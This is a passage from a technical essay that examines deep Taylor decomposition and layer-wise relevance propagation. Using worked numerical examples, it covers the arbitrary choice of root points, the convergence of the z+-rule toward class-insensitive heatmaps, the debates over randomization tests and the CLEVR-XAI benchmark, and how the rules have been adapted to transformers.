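For most rules, the root depends on the input. Under the z⁺-rule, for instance, the root at the top of the deeper example is $(2h_2, h_2)$, which moves whenever $h_2$ changes. The derivative of a hidden neuron's relevance then includes the derivative of its expansion point, as in the trial with a small step at every layer. In the third proposition, the relevance of the layer below includes the general version of this derivative, in which one neuron's expansion point can also depend on the other neurons' activations. The proof applies the product rule to "slope times difference" and keeps the term that was zero when the expansion points were fixed.

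The theory restricts where an expansion point may lie but not how it moves. Sixt and Landgraf infer that one can influence the lower relevances arbitrarily through these derivatives. They do not construct an example, but the deeper network provides one. Both of the following choices are roots of $h_1 - 2h_2$, and both equal (2, 1) at the present activations of (4, 1):

| Root as a function of the activations | Relevance of neuron 1 | The same in terms of the inputs | Expansion point below | Input relevances |
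|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\big(1 + h_2,\ \tfrac{1 + h_2}{2}\big)$ | $h_1 - h_2 - 1$ | $4x_2 - 2$ | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 2) |
| $\big(3 - h_2,\ \tfrac{3 - h_2}{2}\big)$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 3$ | $2x_1 - 4$ | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0) |

The hidden relevances are (2, 0) in both cases. Neuron 2 has zero relevance, and we can make the amount it passes on as small as we like by expanding it at a root close enough to the input. The lower expansion points are inside the correct linear region and have no negative coordinates. Both heatmaps are consistent, but one gives all the relevance to $x_2$ and the other gives it all to $x_1$. The cases differ only in how the upper root would have moved if the activations had been slightly different.

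Nobody would choose these two roots without having the answer in mind. The proposition concerns what the definition permits, and the rules in use are much less arbitrary. The training-free model replaces the true relevance with the activation times a constant, so it doesn't differentiate the moving roots. In practice, the remaining freedom is the choice of a search direction for each neuron, as shown in the first table.

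Sixt's dissertation (2024) restates the conclusion that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient × input. The z⁺-rule is an under-constrained case. It gives definite results, but the theory would have supported many other rules equally well.

### Would smooth activations help?

ReLU networks have linear regions because their neurons have kinks. A smooth activation function such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$ for a neuron with total $z$, has no kinks, so a network that uses it has no linear regions. Sixt and Landgraf consider whether softplus would remove the requirement that the expansion point lie in the same linear region as the input, and they expect that a good approximation might then need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms.

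With other activation functions, the Taylor series may not even converge. If neuron 1 used softplus instead of ReLU, its total of 4 would give an activation of about 4.02. Expanding at a total of zero, where the ReLU version switches off, gives 2.69 to first order. Including terms up to the second, fourth and sixth order gives 4.69, 3.36 and 4.78. The series diverges because around zero it converges only for totals up to about 3.14 in either direction. Softplus is also never exactly zero, so the neuron has no root.

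The fourth proposition identifies a further difficulty in the recursion. The relevance that reaches a layer already contains a derivative of the function above. To expand it, one has to differentiate again, so a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$. The additional term has the form

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial a}\Big|_{\tilde{a}(a)}\right] (a - \tilde{a})$$

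where $a$ stands for a layer's input and $R$ for the relevance above it. In a ReLU network the slope in the brackets is constant within a linear region, which makes the term zero. It is also zero for a smooth network if the expansion point stays fixed. For moving points, Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these chains of derivatives behave.

### A test of the root points

They also checked where the root points of actual rules lie. Their network had ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each. The weights were random, and the biases were zero or negative, as Montavon and colleagues recommend. They did not train the network, arguing that a single network with inconsistent results is enough to disprove a general claim. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, calculated the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient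 at the input.

The test covered LRP-0, the $w^2$-rule, the z⁺-rule and the γ-rule with γ = 1. If all the roots were in the right region, the gradients would always match. No rule achieved this, and for the γ-rule only 38.70% of the roots passed. The true share of valid roots could be even lower, because separate regions can have the same gradient, so a root in the wrong region can pass.

In a second check, the network's output at the root was the same as at the original input in 13.85% of cases for the γ-rule. This can happen in the original example network, where the root (3, −1) switches neuron 1 off but raises neuron 2 from 1 to 5, so the output is still 5. Sixt and Landgraf object that such a root does not explain the output. It does explain the activation of neuron 1, which is all that expanding one neuron is meant to do, but it is certainly not a picture with the object removed.

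It is somewhat unclear which points the test examined. The paper's text places the root where the neuron's total reaches zero, but the printed pseudocode lowers the total by the neuron's relevance. The two methods agree only if relevance equals activation. For neuron 1 in the deeper example, which has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 2, the text's method gives (0.6, 0.2) and the pseudocode's gives (1.8, 0.6). Both points produce relevances of (1.2, 0.8), but only (1.8, 0.6) is inside the input's linear region. The program's relevances matched those of the software library Captum to within $10^{-8}$, but this does not show which points were examined, since both lead to the same heatmap.

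The percentages also come from one small random network. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in more complex networks, which can have far more linear regions. That is plausible, but training also changes the regions, and their experiment does not measure this effect.

### An approximation, and rules chosen by results

A defender of the method can reply that the training-free model was always an approximation. For the modeled relevance of neuron 1, $0.5h_1$, the admissible region is the neuron's entire active side, and the expansion at (0.6, 0.2) is exact. A root that fails the test indicates that the model and the true relevance differ somewhere before the root, not that the algebra is wrong. But a derivation from an approximate model cannot by itself justify trusting the heatmaps, although Holzinger and colleagues used it that way.

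Another reply is that users can choose among the permitted rules by their results. The 2019 overview chapter on LRP recommends different rules for different layers. Sixt and Landgraf find the chapter's reasons vague and quote its advice "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". An understandable heatmap can still be wrong about the network. Measurements such as pixel-flipping are a better basis for the choice, and *Playing the Network Backward* used validation images to choose its settings. But these measurements would support the chosen rule just as much if it had no Taylor derivation.

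Sixt and Landgraf also recommend using several explanation methods with a range of metrics and user tests. They see no way to repair the theory and point to methods with a simpler motivation, such as finding which information one can delete from the input without changing the output.

*Playing the Network Backward* replaces the Taylor derivation with a game in which two players move backwards through the network from the output, choosing at each neuron which connection to follow. They seek high payoffs but also receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, and the temperature $\tau$ controls its size. For the positive terms of a neuron in the first layer, the probability of moving to input $i$ is proportional to $(x_i w_{ij})^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, the game's equilibrium reproduces the αβ-rule for every α and β, including the settings that deep Taylor decomposition did not derive.

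The positive terms of neuron 1 are 3 and 2, so at temperature $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the relevances are (2.4, 1.6). At $\tau = 0.5$ the terms are squared to 9 and 4, which gives relevances of about (2.77, 1.23). This division also has a permitted Taylor root, at about (0.23, 0.38). The game accounts for more rules than deep Taylor decomposition does, but someone still has to choose α, β and τ.

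### Learning the direction from data

PatternAttribution (Kindermans et al., 2018) narrows the choice by learning the root points from data. It builds on the group's earlier argument that the search direction should follow the signal a neuron detects. In the simplest form, each input's component of the direction is proportional to the covariance between that input and the neuron's total, so the search follows the input changes that typically accompany a change in that total.

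For neuron 1, suppose that the two inputs vary independently. Their covariances with the total are then $\text{Var}(x_1)$ and $2\,\text{Var}(x_2)$. Multiplying by the weights gives the proportions in which the neuron divides its relevance:

$$\text{Var}(x_1) : 4\,\text{Var}(x_2)$$

With equal variances the ratio is 1 to 4, the same as under the $w^2$-rule. If the variance of $x_1$ is eight times as large, the ratio is 8 to 4, the relevances are about (2.67, 1.33), and the root is (0.33, 0.33). The data set and the estimation method now determine the root, so two people who agree on both will get the same heatmap.

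PatternAttribution answers the charge that the choice of root point is arbitrary, although it assumes that covariance identifies the signal. It does not settle whether the complete heatmap is informative. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that PatternAttribution is one of several methods whose explanations do not depend on the parameters of later layers.

### The comparison with Shapley values

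Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which a set of four axioms determines uniquely. The axioms apply to a game that assigns a value to every subset of the inputs, for instance the network's output when only those inputs are present:

- The shares add up to the value of the full set.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share.
- An input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
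- If one game is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

The axioms allow only one division, as an example shows in which an input of zero counts as absent. Neuron 1 has a value of 2 when only $x_1$ is present, 1 when only $x_2$ is present, and 4 when both are. This is the sum of three simpler games: one worth 2 whenever $x_1$ is present, one worth 1 whenever $x_2$ is present, and one worth 1 only when both are present. The axioms assign the 2 to $x_1$ and the first 1 to $x_2$, and require the last 1 to be split equally, so the shares are (2.5, 1.5). The same decomposition works for any number of inputs, which is the core of the uniqueness proof.

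The corresponding shares for neuron 2 are (2, −1). Adding the shares of the two neurons gives (4.5, 0.5), the Shapley values of the original network. Permitted Taylor roots produce these shares, (0.5, 0.25) for neuron 1 and (1, 0.5) for neuron 2. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore allows the Shapley values of this network as one heatmap among many, but it has no axioms that would select them. Its stated motivation is the divide-and-conquer principle of breaking a hard problem into easy ones, which guides how to organize the calculation but doesn't determine what the result should be.

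However, uniqueness holds only once the game is fixed. Sarpong and Commey say that how one defines an absent input is often the most consequential modeling choice in Shapley-based methods. They argue that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They also cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

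For neuron 1, choosing which input values count as absent is the same as choosing a root point for the Taylor expansion. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead of the origin, the Shapley values are (2, 2), and if it is (0, 0.5), they are (3, 1). Taylor expansions at these two points give the same relevances.

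## Do the explanations depend on the upper layers?

The last layer of an image classifier determines whether an output stands for "cat" or "dog". If we replace its weights with random numbers, the predictions become useless, and the explanations should change too. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues found that the heatmaps of deep Taylor decomposition barely change. They traced the problem to the z⁺-rule, which the method uses in its hidden layers.

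### Relevance as a product of matrices

For a given image, the z⁺-rule sends fixed fractions of each neuron's relevance to the neurons below. We can write these fractions as a matrix $Z$ with one column per upper neuron and one row per lower neuron. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Passing relevance down through $n$ layers means multiplying by $n$ such matrices:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R^{(n)}$$

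Here $R^{(n)}$ lists the relevances at the top, and $R^{(0)}$ is the heatmap.

Suppose there are two neurons in every layer and every matrix is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

A layer then turns relevances $a$ and $b$ into $0.6a + 0.4b$ and $0.4a + 0.6b$. Their sum stays the same, but their difference shrinks to a fifth. Two opposite starting points quickly become almost the same:

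| Layers passed | All relevance starts at neuron 1 | All relevance starts at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) |

After five layers, the two results differ by only 0.00032 in each entry.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$, in which case multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of $c$. Their theorem says that a product of more and more non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix under these conditions:

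- The matrices approach a limit, and their sizes do not grow forever.
- None of them has a column of zeros, and neither does the limit.
- No two columns of the limit are orthogonal.

Because each column of $Z$ sums to 1, every column of the limiting product is the same vector $c$, scaled to sum to 1. The heatmap is then $f(x)\,c$, the score times a fixed pattern. The upper layers still determine the score but do not affect the pattern. Normalizing the heatmap before displaying it removes the scale too.

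The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of $Z_1$ are arrows in the region where no coordinate is negative, and their non-negative combinations fill a cone. Each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is such a combination, so it lies inside the cone, and the new columns span a narrower one. In the example, the angle between the two columns is 22.6 degrees after one layer, 4.6 after two and 0.04 after five.

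Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no nonzero entry in the same place. This happens when two upper neurons are excited by entirely separate sets of lower neurons, so their relevance never mixes. Convolutional layers are closer to this case than fully connected ones, because each neuron is connected to only a small patch of the layer below. Relevance from distant parts of the image mixes only after several layers of overlapping patches. If each patch covers a single position, the convergence happens separately at each position.

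The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters in practice. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. The directions of the columns converged exponentially fast and were the same up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the convergence only slightly.

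None of this makes the heatmap the same for every image. The matrices contain the activations, so $c$ changes with the input.

### Two outputs with the same heatmap

Similar heatmaps can be correct. In a network of five layers with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no biases, the two top neurons compute almost the same function. Similar heatmaps become a problem when later layers use the small difference between the neurons.

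Suppose we add five more layers in which each neuron has a weight of 3 on the neuron directly below it and −2 on the other one. Each added layer undoes one mixing layer, so for non-negative inputs, the first output of the ten-layer network is $x_1$ and the second is $x_2$.

At the input (1, 1), every activation in the network is 1. To explain the first output, the z⁺-rule starts with relevance (1, 0). In the upper five layers, each neuron has only one positive weight, so the relevance stays at (1, 0). The lower five layers turn it into (0.50016, 0.49984). For the second output, the result is (0.49984, 0.50016). Rounded to two decimals, both heatmaps are (0.50, 0.50), although neither output depends on the other's input.

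A network that connects each input directly to its own output computes the same function, and for that network the z⁺-rule gives the correct heatmaps, (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) lists it as a general limitation of LRP that networks computing the same function can get very different heatmaps.

### Why sensitivity analysis does not have this problem

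Sensitivity analysis gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) for both versions of the network, because it depends only on the function. The gradient is also a product of matrices, one for each layer, but these matrices keep the negative weights. In the ten-layer example, the weights of 3 and −2 multiply the difference between two starting points by five at every layer. Halfway down, the gradient of the first output is (1563, −1562), and the mixing layers turn it back into (1, 0). A rule that drops the negative weights loses this information. With numbers this large, the calculation is also sensitive to small changes in the layers, which fits the observation that gradients in deep networks are noisy.

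Squaring the derivatives can still make sensitivity analysis give two classes the same heatmap, but for another reason. If a classifier has two scores that are always opposite, $s$ and $-s$, their derivatives differ only in sign, and squaring removes the sign. This would happen even in a network with a single layer.

DeepLIFT, a method that passes back differences between the activations for an image and those for a reference image, also keeps the upper layers' information. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other, so a negative weight can turn negative relevance into positive relevance. Sixt and colleagues tested a version without this exchange, and it converged like the z⁺-rule. They concluded that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding this convergence. That is a problem for deep Taylor decomposition, because its definition of a consistent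 heatmap excludes negative relevance.

### Tests on three networks

The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with six layers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Sixt and colleagues calculated all results on 200 images and ran three tests:

1. They explained the correct class and a randomly chosen class, then compared the heatmaps.
2. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had introduced this test in 2018.
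3. They left the network alone but replaced the relevances at an upper layer with random numbers. After propagating two such random vectors downwards, they measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if both point in the same direction.

The first two tests used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Converging methods scored close to 1 when the explained class changed, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical.

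Randomizing the weights separated the methods into the same two groups. A random last layer sometimes made the score negative, which flipped the sign of the whole z⁺ heatmap. The researchers therefore also compared the original heatmap with the inverted one and used the higher similarity.

In the third test, every method except DeepLIFT and gradient × input reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, though convergence was weaker for one setting of the αβ-rule on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

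| Method | Does it converge? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | Yes | All matrices are non-negative |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Negative entries are too weak to prevent it |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Less strongly on VGG-16 | Stronger negative entries, but noisier heatmaps |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly | One direction dominates in each layer |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | It sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU |
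| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance interact |
| Gradient × input | No | It uses the signed weights |

The theorem covers only the z⁺-rule and other rules with non-negative matrices. The evidence on PatternAttribution is empirical and comes from a single set of learned directions.

Sixt and colleagues explain why so few people had noticed the problem. The usual test images contain only one object, so a heatmap that marks this object looks right for any class. It is also easy to blame the network when an explanation seems odd. They allow that the problem may not matter in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where low-level features are informative and there is little conflicting evidence.

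### Can noise pass a randomization test?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also worked on the original LRP paper, defend LRP against part of this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They start by observing that methods that do poorly on tests that randomize the network often do well on tests that alter the image.

They ran a pixel-flipping test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, replacing the 30 most relevant regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the gradient methods did better in the randomization test. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* also reports that the z⁺-rule shared the highest score on VGG-16 for faithfulness to the network's output.

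One explanation is that the similarity index rewards noise. It includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose that a heatmap consists of a fixed pattern with variance 1 and fresh random noise with variance 3. Two such heatmaps have variances of 4 and a covariance of 1, so the factor is about 2/8 = 0.25. This looks like a strong reaction to the new weights, but the pattern has not changed at all. Binder and colleagues prove that if covariances cannot be negative, completely uncorrelated heatmaps get the best possible score. The gradient's good result could therefore partly reflect its noise.

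They also argue that a faithful heatmap should survive randomization of the upper layers to some extent. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot either, so the pixel should remain irrelevant whatever the upper weights are. In an experiment with VGG-16, they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. Uniform areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, and outlines of fish and fingers stayed relevant.

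Networks like ResNet have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Most of the relevance had passed through the skip connection, so an almost unchanged heatmap was the right result.

Another reason is that strongly active neurons tend to remain influential under random weights. For example, suppose one group of neurons has activations of 10 and an equally large group has activations of 1. If the first group's total contribution is positive, zero-mean random weights give the second group an equal or larger contribution only about 3% of the time.

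Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the network's parameters should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether an explanation changes at all, not to rank methods that pass.

This is a good argument against such rankings, but it doesn't undermine Sixt and colleagues' main finding. Their third test neither randomizes the network nor uses the similarity index, and the theorem doesn't depend on any test. Shared lower layers can explain why the heatmaps for two classes look similar, but not why they are almost identical when the classes depend on different inputs, as in the ten-layer example.

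A method can do well on tests that alter images even if its heatmaps are insensitive to the class being explained. If a photograph contains one object, blurring that object lowers the score of the predicted class, so a heatmap that marks the object for every class will do well. Detecting this problem requires explaining several classes for the same image.

### Questions about colored shapes

The most direct dispute concerns a test with known answers. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects on a gray surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because a program generates the scene, the sphere's location is known, and one can calculate how much relevance an explanation assigns to it.

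They trained a 12-layer relation network, a model that compares pairs of image positions, and it answered 93.3% of the test questions correctly. For 39,761 simple questions about a single object, they measured mass accuracy, the share of relevance on the right object. They also measured rank accuracy. If the object covers 500 pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the 500 most relevant pixels that lie on it. The table gives averages over correctly answered questions, and its last two columns again show mass accuracy.

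| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Large objects only | On any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The researchers tried several variants of each method, including squared derivatives for the gradient, and reported the best variant of each. The best LRP setting was the one deep Taylor decomposition prescribes, with the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers and the zᴮ-rule at the pixels. The gradient's disadvantage was much smaller for large objects.

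Arras and colleagues considered these results hard to reconcile with the claim that LRP ignores the upper layers. They suggested that the convergence might become important only in very deep networks. That seems unlikely, because convergence was almost complete in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a relation network that reached 93.47% accuracy. They compared 1,000 z⁺ heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with heatmaps for a different question. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

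The network's structure explains this. Its convolutional layers produce an 8 × 8 grid of features, and the next part of the network processes all 64 × 64 pairs of grid positions, each with an encoding of the question attached. The question therefore affects the activations well below the output, and the z⁺-rule uses those activations to divide relevance among the positions. The answer being explained matters only at the top, where the z⁺-rule starts, and its influence is erased as the rule moves down through the layers.

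Both experiments can be right, because the benchmark measures only whether the heatmap highlights the object the question is about. That object is the same whether one explains "cube" or "sphere". One would expect both heatmaps to highlight it, but to weight its parts differently. Sixt and Landgraf warn that if someone changed the final layers so that the network called cubes spheres, the change would not be visible in the heatmap.

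Arras and colleagues question whether heatmaps for different classes should differ much in ordinary image classification. They argue that a classifier detects all the important features in the image, and only its final linear layer assigns them to classes. This explains some of the similarity between heatmaps, but a user who asks why the network chose one class over another wants to know about that last step.

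### Subtracting another class

One remedy keeps the z⁺-rule and compares two heatmaps. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* applied deep Taylor rules to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and found nearly identical heatmaps for the three most likely classes and for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The paper's explanation is that active ReLU neurons and pooling choices fix the pattern. Sixt and colleagues reject this because gradients depend on the same neurons and choices but do not converge.

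The proposed method, contrastive LRP, computes a second heatmap for everything that is not the target class and subtracts it:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

One can obtain $R_{\text{dual}}$ either by distributing the target's score evenly among all the other classes and propagating it from there, or by reversing the signs of the target's weights in the last layer. In the ten-layer example, both methods give (0.49984, 0.50016) as the second heatmap for the first output. Subtracting it leaves (0.00032, 0), which correctly singles out $x_1$.

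The subtraction leaves a very small difference between two large patterns. With ten mixing layers instead of five, this difference would be about 0.0000001, close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. The absolute size of the contrastive heatmap also reveals little about the score, because the subtraction removes nearly all the relevance. Sixt and colleagues say the underlying convergence remains, and *Contrastive Backpropagation* acknowledges that similar classes still receive similar explanations.

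Contrastive excitation backprop uses a related idea, but subtracts only in the final layer and then continues with the z⁺-rule. This makes the heatmaps more sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues expect this added sensitivity to disappear in a network with additional fully connected layers below the final one.

### Different rules for different layers

Another remedy is to avoid the z⁺-rule in the layers where relevance mixes fastest. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) examined composite rules, which use LRP-0 or the closely related ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. The signed rule in the fully connected layers keeps the classes apart until the relevance reaches the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf confirm that heatmaps from this combination change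 with the explained class.

The upper layers again affect where in the image the relevance goes, but only roughly. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, they can make each of 64 regions brighter or darker. Within each region, the z⁺-rule still produces a nearly fixed pattern. When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16, the composite heatmaps changed mainly by this local scaling.

This is enough for some purposes. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tested composite rules on grids of photographs from different classes, where a good heatmap for one class should mark only the photograph of that class. With the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the γ-rule in most of the convolutional layers, the heatmaps localized the classes well when γ was high, including in the limit where the γ-rule becomes the z⁺-rule. Finding the right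 photograph in a grid requires only coarse information, so this result is consistent with the criticism.

Composite rules help less in ResNet-50. Its only fully connected layer follows an averaging step that treats all positions equally. The convolutional layers below it work on a 7 × 7 grid, where patches of 3 × 3 positions soon overlap across most of the image. Sixt and colleagues found that relevance there still converged across the whole image. In the CLEVR-XAI tests, using the ε-rule in the last three layers was no better than the plain deep Taylor setting, and using it in all the fully connected layers was worse. But that benchmark doesn't compare answers, so it could not have measured the main advantage of composite rules.

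### Heatmaps as information from the input

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) accept that the heatmaps are insensitive to the upper layers. They argue that heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition and guided backpropagation represent the information from the input that the network used in its decision, rather than the importance of each pixel.

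The argument starts with a network that has one hidden layer of random weights. An active ReLU neuron's weight vector points roughly towards the input, since otherwise the neuron's weighted sum would be negative. Adding up many of these vectors therefore gives something close to the input. The plain gradient loses this resemblance because it subtracts some of the vectors.

For example, take eight neurons with unit weight vectors in evenly spaced directions, starting at (1, 0). For the input (1, 0), the active neurons are those at −45, 0 and 45 degrees. If their output weights are 1, 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, −1.41), which is 55 degrees from the input. Leaving out the neuron with the negative output weight gives (1.71, −0.71), which is 22.5 degrees from the input.

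Zheng and colleagues prove that with enough neurons, and random weights that favor no direction, the filtered result approximates the input. They use a second theorem to explain why the effect can build up over several layers, assuming that the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Trained networks meet these conditions less well. In VGG-16, the alignment with the input was weaker after training than with random weights, and the heatmaps lost background details such as leaves but kept the edges of a bird.

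Under this account, randomizing the upper layers doesn't change the heatmap because random weights preserve the alignment, but removing weights should destroy that alignment. The researchers tested this by keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The heatmaps lost much of their content. The researchers present this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they take to predict no change. However, the theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros or orthogonal columns, and removing nearly all the weights is likely to produce both.

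They also disagree with Binder and colleagues about the role of large activations. In VGG-16, they started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its nonzero activations. Both produced the same heatmap when the pass started from high layers, so large activations do not seem to be essential. Rank-one convergence also predicts this result for the z⁺-rule, because the starting vector stops mattering after enough layers.

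Zheng and colleagues fed heatmaps back into the network as if they were images, to test whether a heatmap contains enough information for a decision. They used guided backpropagation and a ResNet-18 that classified 92.47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network's decision stayed much the same for one group of images and changed considerably for the other. The network made more errors in the second group.

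This suggests that the heatmaps contain something the network can use, but the test did not include deep Taylor decomposition. The phrase "information used in the decision" also seems too specific for the z⁺-rule. In the ten-layer example, the rule assigns half the relevance for the first output to $x_2$. The network carries $x_2$ through all its layers, but only the second output uses it.

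## How has the method been carried over to transformers?

Transformers are the networks used in today's language models and many image classifiers. They contain operations that the 2015 derivation does not cover, so researchers have proposed several sets of propagation rules for them. Most of these refer to deep Taylor decomposition, but their expansions differ considerably from the original ones.

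### What changes inside a transformer

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, lets each token collect information from other tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares one token's query with all the keys, which gives a number $x_i$, called a logit, for each token $i$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1:

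$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The output of attention is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a token attends to two others with logits of 1.10 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

The weights in a ReLU layer are fixed after training, so an active neuron is a linear function of its inputs. In attention, the weights and the values both depend on the input. The product 0.75 × 4 = 3 is zero whenever either factor is zero, and its Taylor terms depend entirely on which factor we remove:

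| Root (weight, value) | Relevance of the weight | Relevance of the value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

No single root assigns relevance to both the attention weight and the value, because when either is zero at the root, the derivative with respect to the other is zero too.

Softmax has the opposite problem, because its outputs are always above zero and so it has no root. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation, so it is not piecewise linear either.

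Activations can also be negative. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that gives small negative outputs for some inputs, whereas the z⁺-rule assumes inputs of zero or above. Negative numbers cause particular trouble in skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. As with LRP-0, the relevance shares become very large when the input and output nearly cancel. For example, if the two were 1,001 and −1,000, a relevance of 1 would be split into shares of 1,001 and −1,000.

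### Relevance combined with attention gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start with a formula that they call the generic deep Taylor decomposition. For a layer with inputs $X_j$, outputs $L_i$ and output relevances $R_i$, it is

$$R_j = \sum_i X_j\, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial X_j}\, \frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

The formula contains no root point and amounts to gradient × input for a single layer. In layers with learned weights, Chefer and colleagues keep only the non-negative terms. This extends the z⁺-rule to negative inputs, because a negative input multiplied by a negative weight also gives a positive term.

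For the product 0.75 × 4, the formula assigns 3 to the weight and 3 to the value, twice the available relevance. Chefer and colleagues correct this by rescaling. If the formula gives two parts totals of $S_u$ and $S_v$, and the incoming relevance is $R$, the rescaled totals are

$$\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}\, R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S_v|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}\, R$$

The weight and the value then each get a relevance of 1.5. In the skip connection, the parts get about 0.5002 and 0.4998 instead of 1,001 and −1,000. The relevances no longer become very large, but the part that contributed −1,000 now has positive relevance.

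The final heatmap does not consist of these relevances. Attention runs in parallel in several "heads", each with its own matrix of attention weights. For each attention layer $b$, Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They keep the positive products, average them over the heads and add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection. Multiplying the resulting matrices across all $B$ layers gives the token scores:

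$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The heatmap is the row of $C$ for the classification token, an extra token that the network uses to predict the class. The heatmap's entries are not shares of the prediction score. If the relevance of an attention weight were exactly gradient × input, multiplying it by the gradient again would square the derivative, much as sensitivity analysis does.

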